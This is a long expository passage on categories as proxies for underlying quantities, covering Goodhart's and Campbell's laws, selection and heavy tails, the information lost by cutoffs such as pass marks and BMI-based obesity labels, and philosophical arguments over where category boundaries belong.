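# Categories as proxies for underlying quantities, and how proxies diverge from what they track

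## What a category stands in for, and what it means for a proxy to diverge

A category, such as "obese", "blue" or "passed", is a group of cases that people treat alike. It replaces something graded or many-sided, the *underlying quantity*, with one word, and people act on the word because the quantity is hard to measure or awkward to use. Researchers study these substitutions mostly in statistics and epistemology, but also in economics, psychology and, lately, machine learning. They ask how much information about the quantity the word preserves, and what happens when people start to choose or reward by a stand-in.

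An examiner marks each exam paper out of 100, and the university passes every student who scores at least 40. That 40 is the *cutoff*, the value of a quantity at which the label changes. The *label* is the "pass" or "fail" on a student's record, and it can be wrong, since a clerk can type it into the wrong row. The university's *goal* is to know whether its students are competent, or to make them more so. The mark is a *proxy*, the thing the university observes, rewards or selects on in place of the goal.

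A "pass" stands in for the mark, which in turn stands in for competence. Anyone who has the marks can see what "pass" leaves out: students with 40 and 85 both pass, while a student with 39 fails by one point. It is harder to check how well marks reflect competence, because nobody has a list of true competences to compare them with. Suppose, though, that competence could be placed on the same 100-point scale. The *discrepancy* is then the mark minus the competence, so a student with a competence of 42 who scores 39 has a discrepancy of −3. Discrepancies that come from luck, such as which topics came up, average out over several exams, but those that come from a knack for exam technique do not.

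Together, the two steps are most misleading near the cutoff. Suppose that competence in a very large class averages 50 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10, and that discrepancies between score and competence average zero with a standard deviation of 5. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and neither depends on the other. If one student fails with 39 and another passes with 41, there is about a 40% chance that the one who failed is more competent. Their marks are only weak evidence of a small difference in competence, but someone reading the record sees one pass and one fail.

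### Lost detail, selected error and gaming

People often run together three failures that have different causes and different remedies. The same exam can show them apart.

If a university records only "pass" or "fail" and throws away the marks, it loses the variation in marks on each side of the cutoff, even if nobody ever uses the records. A finer label, such as "distinction", would preserve some of that variation, and keeping the marks would preserve all of it.

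Suppose the university kept the marks, and a donor now offers a bursary to the top 1% of last year's candidates. No candidate could have known about the bursary, so none changed their behaviour to win it. The winners' marks will still overstate their competence. *Selection* means keeping the cases that score highest on the proxy, and stronger selection keeps a smaller share. A very high mark usually comes from both high competence and a favourable discrepancy, so selecting on marks selects for both. In the class above, the top 10% average about 70 in marks and 66 in competence, while the top 1% average about 80 and 74, so the gap grows from four points to six. A finer label would not reduce this gap, because the error is in the mark itself.

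Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model this effect with a proxy that equals the goal plus random noise and a regulator who admits every case above a threshold. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target.) Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect the most fundamental of its kind, and unavoidable for any inexact measure. The donor can expect it and discount the top marks accordingly.

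Next year the donor announces the bursary in advance, so candidates can respond. Some study harder, which raises both their competence and their marks, and the donor has no complaint. Others memorise model answers or seek favours from a friendly marker. This is *gaming*, which means changing the proxy, or a case's label, without the change in the goal that it should indicate. Staff can do it too. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which adds nothing to learning and makes the grades a less useful measure of it. Economists have since measured this kind of manipulation in real exams. Last year's discount for luck will now be too small, because the rule has created new discrepancies between marks and competence.

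It is not always clear what counts as gaming a measure. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises marks without cheating, but also without quite teaching the subject. Manheim and Garrabrant note that scores on two different tests would probably correlate less well after such drilling, though the overall outcome need not be worse. They describe four mechanisms of divergence: noise, extreme cases, interventions that break a causal link, and adversaries. Real cases often involve more than one.

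### Correlation and tails

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together exactly along a line, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy that does not depend on the goal. The correlation between proxy and goal is then 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the spread of the discrepancies divided by the spread of the goal. For the class above, ε is 5/10 and the correlation is 0.89. A candidate who scores ten marks higher than another is, on average, eight points ahead in competence.

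The correlation of 0.89 between mark and competence holds across the whole class, but among the top 1% by marks it is only about 0.53, even though the exam is the same. These students' marks lie close together, so discrepancies between mark and competence account for more of the differences that remain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang test whether a measure has stopped being a good one by tracking this correlation within the top share as that share shrinks.

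Strict selection can still make sense when the correlation is weaker. The top 1% are still about eight points more competent than the top 10%, so a donor who wants competent winners does well to be strict. A claim that a proxy "diverges" from its goal can mean that the proxy overstates the goal by a growing amount, that it ranks the selected cases poorly, or that the goal stops improving, or falls, while the proxy keeps rising. Pushing a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving is called *overoptimisation*, and only this third kind of divergence gives the donor a reason to stop.

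Whether matters get that far depends heavily on *tails*, the extreme ends of a distribution. Under the normal distribution assumed so far, a discrepancy of 25 marks or more in the candidate's favour turns up about once in 3.5 million papers. But if an addition error gives the candidate 30 extra marks in one paper out of every 1,000, such discrepancies turn up about once in 1,200 papers. The tail has become *heavy*, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

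Across the whole class, the flaw barely changes the correlation, which still rounds to 0.89. But if 100,000 candidates sit the exam and everyone who scores above 85 gets a bursary, about 87 candidates qualify without an adding-up error, and their average competence is near 80. Another 33 or so qualify because of an error, and their average competence is near 60. More than a quarter of the bursaries therefore result from adding-up errors, and checking the correlation across all candidates would not reveal this.

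### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law gets its name from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and began to guide policy by a more accessible quantity, the growth of some measure of the money supply. Britain adopted a new system of monetary management in 1971. In a paper written for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as chief adviser to the Bank of England, described running that system as troublesome. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, identifies the paper as the first reference to the law. The paper is best known from its reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

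*Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own later account reposted by a blog on central banking, explains what prompted his remark. Each country had tended to pick the monetary measure with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart therefore remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a passing joke. He says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, unlike the economist Robert Lucas's critique from about the same time, which holds that a change of policy changes the behaviour of the people subject to it.

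Goodhart's explanation is mostly about such reactions. People under control have a reason to adjust to the target, and the authorities have a reason to overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. But his explanation probably also covers the donor's problem with last year's marks. A central bank that chooses the measure with the best past fit from several candidates is choosing partly for luck, and should expect the fit to worsen even if no banker reacts. Goodhart's remark does not separate the two effects, and 1973–74 also brought an oil shock and a property boom and bust. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, excludes luck by reading the law as being about regularities that were real but depended on the institutions in place when someone collected the data, though the evidence of 1975 could not establish so clear a distinction.

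The American psychologist Donald Campbell meanwhile reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably has precedence. His conclusion, now known as Campbell's law, is that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

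In his police example, judging a force by the share of crimes it solves can corrupt both the number and the justice system. Officers can inflate the number by leaving a complaint unrecorded until they have solved the crime. Justice is corrupted when a burglar caught in the act gets a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed. In another of his cases, Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when the target was weight and the smallest when it was the number of nails.

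Campbell rightly called this evidence predominantly anecdotal. His closest thing to a comparison is Chicago, where he trusted the census more than the vote count, even though officials guarded the vote far more carefully. Jobs and money had always depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. This fits his law, but it is only one city, and elections differ from censuses in many other ways.

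The wording of Goodhart's law most often quoted now comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in an article on the auditing of British universities (*'Improving ratings'*, 1997), "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) credits her with restating Goodhart more succinctly and generally, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her immediate subject was exams. In the passage quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, she goes back to a 1792 proposal to mark all answers numerically so that examiners could rank the candidates. Once they could measure attainment, they could also set targets for it. Her next sentence makes the more modest claim that the more people come to expect good exam results, the less well the results distinguish between individuals.

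Strathern's slogan is easier to remember than Goodhart's sentence, but it makes a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote that a regularity will "tend to" collapse, and only under pressure for control; Strathern's version omits "tend to". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, loosens the law further by defining it as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, with no mention of a target. Alison Wolf comes closer to the mechanism in a talk on educational assessment, where she says that people, unlike beams, do not lie still for measurement, least of all when it affects their futures. None of these wordings covers the bursary awarded on last year's marks, where the measure misleads even though nobody has changed their behaviour in response to it.

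### What a theorem, an experiment and an audit can each show

Anecdotes like Campbell's show that a failure can happen. We need other kinds of evidence to learn how often, how badly and why it happens, and those kinds are not interchangeable.

A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions, for every case that meets them, and the result can depend almost entirely on which assumptions are made. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if goal and discrepancy are both normal, the correlation among the top cases fades to zero, but extremely slowly. If the discrepancy instead has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the correlation among the top cases turns negative, and further selection does harm. A university can't learn from either result which kind of discrepancy its exam has. Likewise, the calculations about the class above hold for that invented class, but not necessarily for a real one.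 Philosophical arguments also reason from premises, but these are usually judgements about cases, which a reader may reject.

To isolate a cause, a university could run an experiment in which it announces the bursary to half its classes, chosen at random, and later gives every class a second test with no reward. If marks predicted results on the second test less well in the classes that knew of the bursary, the announcement would be the likely reason, because chance alone decided which classes heard it. Experimenters usually have to accept small stakes and short time spans to get this control, so they may miss cheating that students would attempt for a degree but not for a gift voucher.

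Field studies involve real stakes, but other events at the time can also affect the results, as they did for the central banks in 1973–74. To separate the causes, researchers need some feature of the setting, such as a sharp cutoff. An audit compares labels already in use with a better measurement of the goal. It can measure the discrepancy but doesn't explain its cause, and it is only as good as the better measurement, which may not exist for something like competence.

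## Calculating what a category keeps and what it loses

Someone who knows only that a student passed can still guess the student's mark. If large misses matter much more than small ones, the best guess is the average mark of everyone who passed. The *expected squared error* measures how good such guesses are. It is the squared difference between the guess and the true value, averaged over all cases. When the guess is the average, this error equals the variance of the marks within the category, which is small for a good category.

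### A number from 1 to 8

In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, the blogger Zack Davis (2021) starts with a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely. With no hint, the best guess is 4.5, which is off by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 with equal probability. The squares of those errors are 0.25, 2.25, 6.25 and 12.25, which average 5.25.

Suppose a hint reveals whether the number is even or odd. If it is even, the candidates are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the best guess is 5. The misses are 3, 1, 1 and 3, with squares 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. If it is odd, the best guess is 4 and the misses are the same. The hint lowers the average squared error from 5.25 to 5.

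A different hint reveals whether the number is from 1 to 4 or from 5 to 8. For the lower half, the best guess is 2.5, which misses by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, giving a mean squared error of 1.25. For the upper half, the best guess is 6.5 and the mean squared error is the same, so the hint reduces the overall mean squared error from 5.25 to 1.25.

Both hints rule out four of the eight numbers, so both give one *bit*, the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Someone who has to name the exact number has a one in four chance of being right after either hint. The difference between the hints matters only to someone who prefers a small error to a large one.

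The error always falls by the variance of the group averages, which is quicker to calculate. For the numbers from 1 to 8, the odd and even groups average 4 and 5, each half a unit from the overall average of 4.5, so the error falls by 0.5² = 0.25. The lower and upper halves average 2.5 and 6.5, each two units away, so it falls by 2² = 4. The original variance is 5.25, so "even or odd" keeps about 5% of it and "low or high" keeps about 76%.

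### Blue eggs and red cubes

Most things have more than one feature. In Davis's second example, a factory sorts objects from a conveyor belt. A camera system scores each object's blueness and "eggness" from 0 to 7, and an expensive scanner detects whether the object contains the metal vanadium. Nearly all the objects are either blue eggs with vanadium or red cubes without it.

An engineer could describe the belt with a table of the probability of every combination, which has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 entries. Only 127 of these are free, because they must all add up to 1 and the last therefore follows from the rest.

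Davis instead supposes a hidden variable, the object's category. Blue eggs and red cubes each make up 48% of objects, and an "other" class makes up the remaining 4%. A blue egg scores 5, 6 or 7 on each scale, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A red cube scores 0, 1 or 2 with the same probabilities, and the other objects score anything from 0 to 7 with equal probability. Every blue egg contains vanadium and nothing else does.

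Once one knows the category, the features are independent of one another, and their probabilities multiply:

P(blueness, eggness, vanadium | category) = P(blueness | category) × P(eggness | category) × P(vanadium | category)

Blueness and eggness have a correlation of about 0.90 across the whole belt but zero among the blue eggs alone, where an egg that scores 7 for shape is no bluer, on average, than one that scores 5. The two features are correlated across the belt only because each depends on the category.

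The engineer now needs three category shares, 24 probabilities for blueness, 24 for eggness and six for vanadium, for a total of 57 numbers instead of 127. This slightly understates the saving, because Davis counts redundant entries in the 57 but not in the 127. Without them, the total is 47. The saving grows quickly with more features. With ten eight-point scales, the full table would need over a billion free numbers, while a three-category model would need 212.

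The engineer can also use the model to predict unobserved features. Suppose a black-and-white photo shows an object with an eggness of 7. Blue eggs with that score make up 0.48 × 1/4 = 12% of everything on the belt, other objects with that score make up 0.04 × 1/8 = 0.5%, and no red cubes have it. The object is therefore a blue egg with probability 12/12.5 = 96%, and the engineer can expect it to contain vanadium without running the scanner.

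Davis measures error in this factory by straight-line distance, counting vanadium as 1 if present and 0 if not. He published the code as *calculations for "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception"* (2021). Without a label, blueness and eggness each contribute a variance of 6.69 and vanadium contributes 0.25, for a total of 13.63. With the label, blueness and eggness each have a variance of 0.5 among eggs and among cubes, and 5.25 among the other objects. The weighted average for each is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 5.25 = 0.69. Vanadium contributes nothing, because the label determines whether it is present. The total falls to 1.38, so the three labels keep about 90% of the variance.

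He then deliberately draws an irregular boundary. The altered "blue egg" category still contains every blue egg, but it also includes a thin strip across the diagram containing the red cubes with an eggness of 2 and a blueness of 1 or 2. These are three-sixteenths of all cubes and about 15% of the altered category. The error now falls only to about 4.12, of which about 3.55 comes from inside the altered category, where the average describes neither eggs nor cubes well. Davis uses the example in a dispute over whether people may draw boundaries for reasons other than prediction, but the added squared error is the same whichever side is right.

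### Independence and distance

Squared error depends on a measure of distance, and Davis has admitted that his choice of measure is ad hoc. By size, 2 is closer to 3 than to 8, but someone who cares only whether a number is even would group 2 with 8. For that person, "even or odd" would be the perfect category.

John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of abstraction, proposes that the independence in the factory matters more than distance. He treats a cluster as a set of things that become independent of one another given some summary of the cluster. For example, someone who already knows how oaks typically grow learns almost nothing about the next oak by measuring one. The word "oak" is useful because it points to that summary.

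*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates the idea with two drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones, and he adds random purple lines of his own. Anyone who knows the green lines can learn nothing more about Bob's picture from Alice's. The green lines therefore summarise what the pictures share, and they can be found without deciding how to measure the difference between two drawings.

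In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different hidden variables. They give simple conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its hidden variables are a function of the other's. That would help to explain how two people can mean the same thing by "tree". But the theorem cannot establish how often the world meets its conditions. The review *Natural Abstractions* writes out proofs of several of Wentworth's results and criticises the programme's progress. It presents the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions as a hypothesis.

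Independence also can't replace distance in every case. A single number from 1 to 8 has no second feature to become independent of, so Wentworth's test gives no reason to prefer "low or high" to "even or odd".

Davis's engineer gets the blueness and eggness scores from a colleague, who has already done much of the hard work of turning pixels into features useful for sorting. Wentworth's answer is roughly that a learner could find such features itself by applying the same test at a lower level, starting with the pixels. It would look for functions of the pixels that make parts of the image independent of one another, then for functions of those functions, and so on. It remains open whether this is enough, and a learner may also need built-in assumptions, such as that pictures come from three-dimensional scenes.

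### Cutting a bell curve into groups

Only a few stray objects in Davis's factory score 3 or 4, so there is an obvious place for a boundary. Exam marks and body weights have no such gap, but one can still ask which cutoffs lose the least information. The statistician David Cox (1957) looked for the grouping of a variable that retains as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for the normal distribution.

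One way to measure the loss is to square the correlation between the original values and the grouped ones. *Grouping continuous data in discrete intervals* (1987) does this for four population distributions. When each case's grouped value is its group's average, the squared correlation equals the share of variance kept, as in the 1-to-8 example.

A normal variable with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 can be split into two groups at 0. The density of the upper half is twice the bell curve, 2 × e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), for x above 0. Its average is the integral of x times this density from 0 upwards. The integral of x·e^(−x²/2) over that range is 1, so the average is 2/√(2π) = √(2/π), or about 0.798. By symmetry, the lower half averages −0.798. The variance of the two group averages is (√(2/π))² = 2/π, or about 0.637. Two groups therefore keep about 64% of the variance and lose 36%.

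Calculating the result for more groups requires a computer. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes, 2018) gives the best group averages and the remaining error for several distributions. The shares of variance kept can be calculated from these figures. The logistic distribution in the table has somewhat heavier tails than the normal, and the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has much heavier ones.

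| Number of groups | Normal | Logistic | t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 | 81% | 77% | 59% |
| 4 | 88% | 85% | 69% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% | 76% |

For a normal variable, the first few groups keep most of the variance, and a fifth adds less than four percentage points. The best three groups put about 27% of cases at each end and 46% in the middle, though equal thirds would still keep 79% of the variance. Labels keep much less when the variable has heavy tails, because a few extreme cases hold much of the variance and a broad group combines them with ordinary cases. In the eight-group solution for the t-distribution, the two outermost groups have averages about eight standard deviations from the centre, so two of the eight labels go to cases that hardly ever occur.

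Researchers often use a *median split*, replacing a measurement with "high" or "low" according to which side of the median it falls on. This weakens the measurement's correlation with other quantities. If X and Y are both normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, then Y equals rX plus an error unrelated to X. The split replaces X with a label that is +1 above the median and −1 below it. The new correlation is the average of Y times the label, which equals r times the average absolute value of X, or r√(2/π). The split therefore multiplies the correlation by about 0.80, so a correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.40. A study would then need about 57% more people to detect a modest correlation as reliably as before.

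The psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1983, and the statisticians Douglas Altman and Patrick Royston in 2006, warned researchers about this loss of information. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* cites a reanalysis of trials of exercise in pregnancy, in which splitting body mass index into two groups lost as much information as discarding about a third of the participants' data, close to the theoretical 36%.

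*Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, says that doctors need categories to make decisions but statistical analysis does not. It also warns against trying many cutoffs and keeping the one with the smallest P value, which favors cutoffs that did well partly by luck. Using the median as the cutoff avoids that bias but still loses the differences between patients on the same side of it.

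Cutoffs away from the middle usually keep less of the variance. If a share p of a normal population falls below the cutoff, the label keeps h²/(p(1 − p)) of the variance, where h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. In the exam class described earlier, marks average 50 with a standard deviation of about 11.2, and a cutoff of 40 fails about 19% of students. "Pass" and "fail" then keep about 47% of the variance in marks. Marks account for 80% of the variance in competence, so the label keeps about 38% of the variance in competence (0.47 × 0.80).

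### Body mass index and "obesity"

The medical label "obesity" has the same two steps, since it stands in for body mass index (BMI), which stands in for body fat. BMI is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and doctors have usually called a BMI of 30 or more obesity. *Defining disease or delaying care* (2026) notes that BMI overstates risk in muscular people and understates it in people with a lot of fat around their organs.

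How well the BMI label tracks fat depends on how fat is measured. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Body Mass Index, Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis, and Waist-to-Hip Ratio* (2026) compared BMI with DEXA, an X-ray scan that separates fat from other tissue, in 399 Saudi adults. When the researchers defined obesity by the percentage of the body that is fat, the BMI label had no false alarms but missed 236 of the 332 people with obesity, catching only 28.9%. When they used kilograms of fat divided by height squared, it caught 68.5%. BMI's correlation with fat also rose, from 0.60 under the first measure to 0.84 under the second. The closer match is partly expected, because BMI also divides kilograms by height squared. The volunteers were a convenience sample, so the exact rates may not apply to other Saudis.

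False alarms were just as rare in a cohort from randomly chosen households in Cameron County, Texas. *Excess Adiposity Without Obesity in a High-Risk Population* (2025) found that 755 of the 756 adults with a BMI of 30 or more had excess fat, defined as meeting at least one other criterion or having a BMI of at least 40. But 1,378 of the 1,465 participants met this definition, so the BMI label missed 623 people with excess fat, or 45% of them.

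These are different kinds of accuracy, and people in the debate sometimes confuse them. *Prevalence of Pre‐Clinical Obesity Among US Adults* (2026) cites 98% agreement between BMI and scans as a reason to doubt that doctors need a new definition. *Diagnostic Performance of BMI and Waist Circumference in Detecting Excess Adiposity* (2026) describes a similar figure, a sensitivity of 98.4%, from a study whose definition of excess fat already included a high BMI. Because BMI helped define the cases, it would rarely miss them. Such figures support trusting a high BMI, but they are poor evidence that a lower one rules out excess fat.

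The new definition came from a commission of 58 experts convened with *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*. *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) recommends BMI only for screening and for studying populations. To diagnose obesity in an individual, a doctor should measure body fat directly, or find a high BMI together with a high waist circumference, waist-to-hip ratio or waist-to-height ratio. Two high waist-based measures are enough at any BMI, and above a BMI of 40 the doctor can assume excess fat.

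The commission then separates *clinical obesity*, in which excess fat already impairs organs or daily activities, from *preclinical obesity*, in which it does not. Rubino and colleagues say that obesity is biologically a continuum and that they divide it because doctors have to decide whom to treat.

The largest reclassification is in *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort* (Fourman, Awwad and colleagues, 2025), which applied the new rules to 301,026 American adults. The share classified as having obesity rose from 42.9% to 68.6%, with 25.9% of participants gaining the label because of their waist measurements. The commission's critics and supporters had both worried that BMI overdiagnosed obesity, but the extra measurements removed the label from only 0.2% of participants.

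Part of the reason is that the confirming measures are easy to meet. *Preclinical and clinical obesity* (2026) found that the waist-to-height ratio confirmed 99.9% of BMI-based obesity in a US survey, while X-ray scans confirmed 91.6%. In a German cohort, the waist-to-hip ratio confirmed only 73.1%. So whether someone keeps the label can depend on which measure the doctor uses.

Estimates of clinical obesity depend even more on such choices. Fourman and colleagues found it in 36.1% of their participants. *Operational Approach to the Lancet 2025 Obesity Framework in Mexican Adults* (2026) found it in 19.6% of Mexican adults, and 23.2% of those cases had a BMI below 30. *Unpacking adiposity* (2026) reports an estimate of 9.7% from a US survey and concludes that variation on this scale makes it hard to judge how useful the criterion is. The populations differ, but so do the rules researchers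 apply. *Prevalence of pre-clinical and clinical obesity in adults* (2025), which pooled surveys from 56 countries, counted only people with a BMI of at least 30, so its estimates of clinical obesity could not exceed those based on BMI alone. Among women in Malawi, 5.6% had obesity by BMI alone and 2.6% had clinical obesity.

The new label does help predict health outcomes. In the American cohort, people newly classified as obese by waist measurements developed diabetes at about 2.1 times the rate of people without obesity, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For people who had both high waist measurements and a high BMI, the figure was almost four times. Over a median follow-up of four years, however, the label's ability to predict death seems to come almost entirely from the organ criterion. Compared with people who had neither obesity nor organ dysfunction, those with clinical obesity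 died at 2.7 times the rate, and those with organ dysfunction but no obesity died at 2.8 times the rate. Preclinical obesity made no clear difference to the death rate.

People who lose the label are not necessarily healthy either. *The impact of the Lancet Commission definition of obesity on its prevalence* (2026) found that the few East Asian participants who no longer counted as obese under that definition still had worse long-term outcomes than people of normal weight.

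A more accurate label can also do less to distinguish people. In the Texas cohort, "BMI of 30 or more" divides people almost equally and so gives nearly one bit of information per person. "Excess fat" applies to 94% of them and gives about 0.32 bits. If body fat in the cohort followed a normal distribution, a cutoff that put 94% of people on one side would keep only about a quarter of the variance in body fat. The "excess fat" label would therefore give a doctor little help in identifying which of these patients had the most fat.

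### Features, distances and populations

Every figure above depends on which features are chosen for prediction. If colour doesn't matter in Davis's factory and blueness is dropped, the starting error is 6.94, which the natural categories lower to 0.69 and the irregular ones to 1.81. A category can also look compact with one set of features and irregular with another. Davis gives the example of "poison". Cyanide and hemlock belong together for anyone predicting effects on human health, but a chemist who had never met a human would see no reason to group them. Theobromine, found in chocolate, would count as a poison for dogs but not for people.

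The error also depends on how distance is measured. Davis's measure gives vanadium little weight, although the factory processes blue eggs to get it. Suppose the presence of vanadium counted as ten units instead of one, with the same objects and category boundaries. The natural categories would still leave an error of 1.38, because they predict vanadium perfectly, but the irregular ones would leave about 12.4. That is nine times the error of the natural categories, up from three times.

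The calculations also assume a stable population. A cutoff that suits one group can fit another badly, which is why the BMI cutoff for obesity is usually 30 but is 27.5 for Asian populations. Populations also change over time, even when nobody is gaming the label. If next year's exam class averages 70 with the same spread, and the university leaves the cutoff at 40, fewer than one student in 250 will fail. "Pass" and "fail" will then keep about 3% of the variance in marks, down from 47%.

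## Arguments over what decides where a boundary goes

Calculating error requires first choosing features and a measure of distance. The calculation can't settle that choice, or whether error is all that matters when drawing a boundary. Writers on categories disagree about both. Some hold that boundaries should follow clusters in the world. Others hold that the world leaves boundaries partly open, so people may settle the rest by weighing consequences. Researchers who model the evolution of language add that words tend to group things that call for the same action, whether or not those things form a cluster.

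### Clusters, consequences and successful action

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in "A Human's Guide to Words", a series of online essays from 2008, that boundaries should follow clusters of similar things. He pictures each thing as a point in a space with one dimension for every property, so things that are alike in many ways lie close together. A useful word picks out such a cluster, which lets someone who recognises an object by a few features guess its other features. A definition can therefore be wrong if the things it groups together have little in common.

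In academic philosophy, Richard Boyd holds a similar view of *natural kinds*, the groupings that scientists discover rather than invent. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because of causal mechanisms. *Regulatory Kinds* (Brewer, 2025) summarises his test, the "accommodation condition", which requires a classification to match stable causal patterns so that people can generalise from some members to others. Boyd had biological groups in mind, but he also counts social categories that pass the test as natural kinds.

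In "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories" (2014), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that consequences should decide where a category's boundary goes. He defends the Bible against people who mock it for calling whales fish. He imagines that King Solomon has one ministry for sea creatures and another for land animals, and whales belong with the fish because whaling takes ships. Alexander also compares category boundaries to national borders. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Borders Are Subjective*, he writes that no single border between Israel and Palestine is correct, and that some proposals would be much stupider than others but "would not be false."

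One version of the analogy that Davis sets out to answer illustrates the trade-offs with Israel and Palestine. If Palestine gets both the West Bank and Gaza, and Israel gets both Tel Aviv and the southern city of Eilat, then a strip of land joining the two parts of one country cuts the other in half, so a diplomat can only weigh the drawbacks of one border against those of another.

In *Games and Kinds*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2019) challenges the idea that words reliably track clusters of properties. She uses *similarity-maximising games* to model which words a population would end up with if it kept the ones that worked. In these games, a sender sees some state of the world and sends one of a few signals, and a receiver hears the signal and acts. Both get the same reward, which is larger the better the act suits the state, and strategies that bring larger rewards become more common.

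She finds that words can group similar things together and still be conventional. Suppose two words have to cover eight compass points. Any four neighbouring points make a compact group, so there are four equally good ways to divide the compass in half, and which one a population adopts is an accident.

O'Connor puts more weight on cases where success depends on something other than similarity. Suppose the numbers from 1 to 8 are now the shades of an edible root, from pale to dark, and people must cook the two palest and the two darkest but can eat the middle four raw. With one word for "cook it" and another for "eat it raw", a listener would always know what to do. Yet both groups have an average shade of 4.5, so the two words account for none of the variance in shade. "Pale" (1 to 4) and "dark" (5 to 8) would account for 76% of it, but a listener relying on them would choose the right action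 only half the time.

O'Connor makes a similar case for perception in *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, where she expects evolved categories to group things for which the same actions are effective. She grants that intuition could lead to this conclusion, since evolution responds to payoffs, but thinks the games add a mathematical justification and clarify the concepts.

### Dolphins, poison and the choice of features

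Davis replied to Alexander, without naming him, in a 2019 essay, "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, he explains that he wrote the essay out of frustration with arguments over transgender issues. He thinks that people have to defend a claim such as "trans women are women" on empirical grounds and can't make it true by definition. His argument about boundaries is more general, and readers can assess it without settling that dispute.

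Davis and Alexander are closer on dolphins than their essays suggest. Ancient sailors had good reason to want one word for finned things that swim. Dolphins fit that group by shape and habitat, and someone who knows only that an animal belongs to it can predict fins and a streamlined body. Predicting gills and eggs would be a mistake, because dolphins breathe and give birth as other mammals do. Davis accepts grouping dolphins either with finned swimmers or with mammals, since each grouping captures a real pattern in different features.

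Davis denies, however, that anyone can move dolphins from one category to another and go on predicting as before. If a person calls dolphins fish but still expects them to breathe air, he argues, that person has changed only the word and is using a separate concept of dolphins to make the prediction.

The category "poison" is useful because people value health, but people don't decide which substances kill. Davis contrasts two reasons for not classifying a pill as a poison. One is that it doesn't harm people who swallow it, and the other is that its manufacturer would sue. A patient can learn about the pill only from the first reason.

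Alexander need not object to any of this. In *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others*, an exchange among readers of his essay, one defender says our choices of category "aren't 100% arbitrary" and that Alexander never claimed they were. Another reader shows that a category made for one purpose can be less useful for another. Ancient Hindu astronomers counted nine *graha*: the five planets visible to the naked eye, the Sun, the Moon, and the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. The category suited their work because all nine were moving points whose positions they had to predict. But it was less likely to lead anyone to a single underlying explanation like the one Kepler found for the planets.

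Perhaps some categories are better than others because they serve more purposes. In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2015) argues that natural kinds are categories that suit our aims and those of a wide range of other possible agents. Her principle is ultimately subjective, since it starts from what agents want, but the kinds it picks out are fairly independent of any one point of view. "Mammal" probably does well by this standard, while "poison" does worse because a dog would need a different list of poisons.

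O'Connor's challenge looks less severe if one measures the distance between roots by the preparation they need instead of by their shade, because the words for cooked and raw roots then follow a perfect cluster. O'Connor says that defenders of clusters can retreat to *promiscuous realism*, the view that the world supports many real classifications, each suited to different interests. They then have to give up hope of finding the right categories by studying properties alone, without first asking what anyone wants to do.

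### The engineer who gets paid by the label

The serious disagreement begins when someone knows what the listeners want to predict but moves the boundary for another reason. They might say they value that boundary for its own sake. Davis answers in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* that any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of something valued, so the description explains nothing. A real preference should produce a consistent pattern of choices.

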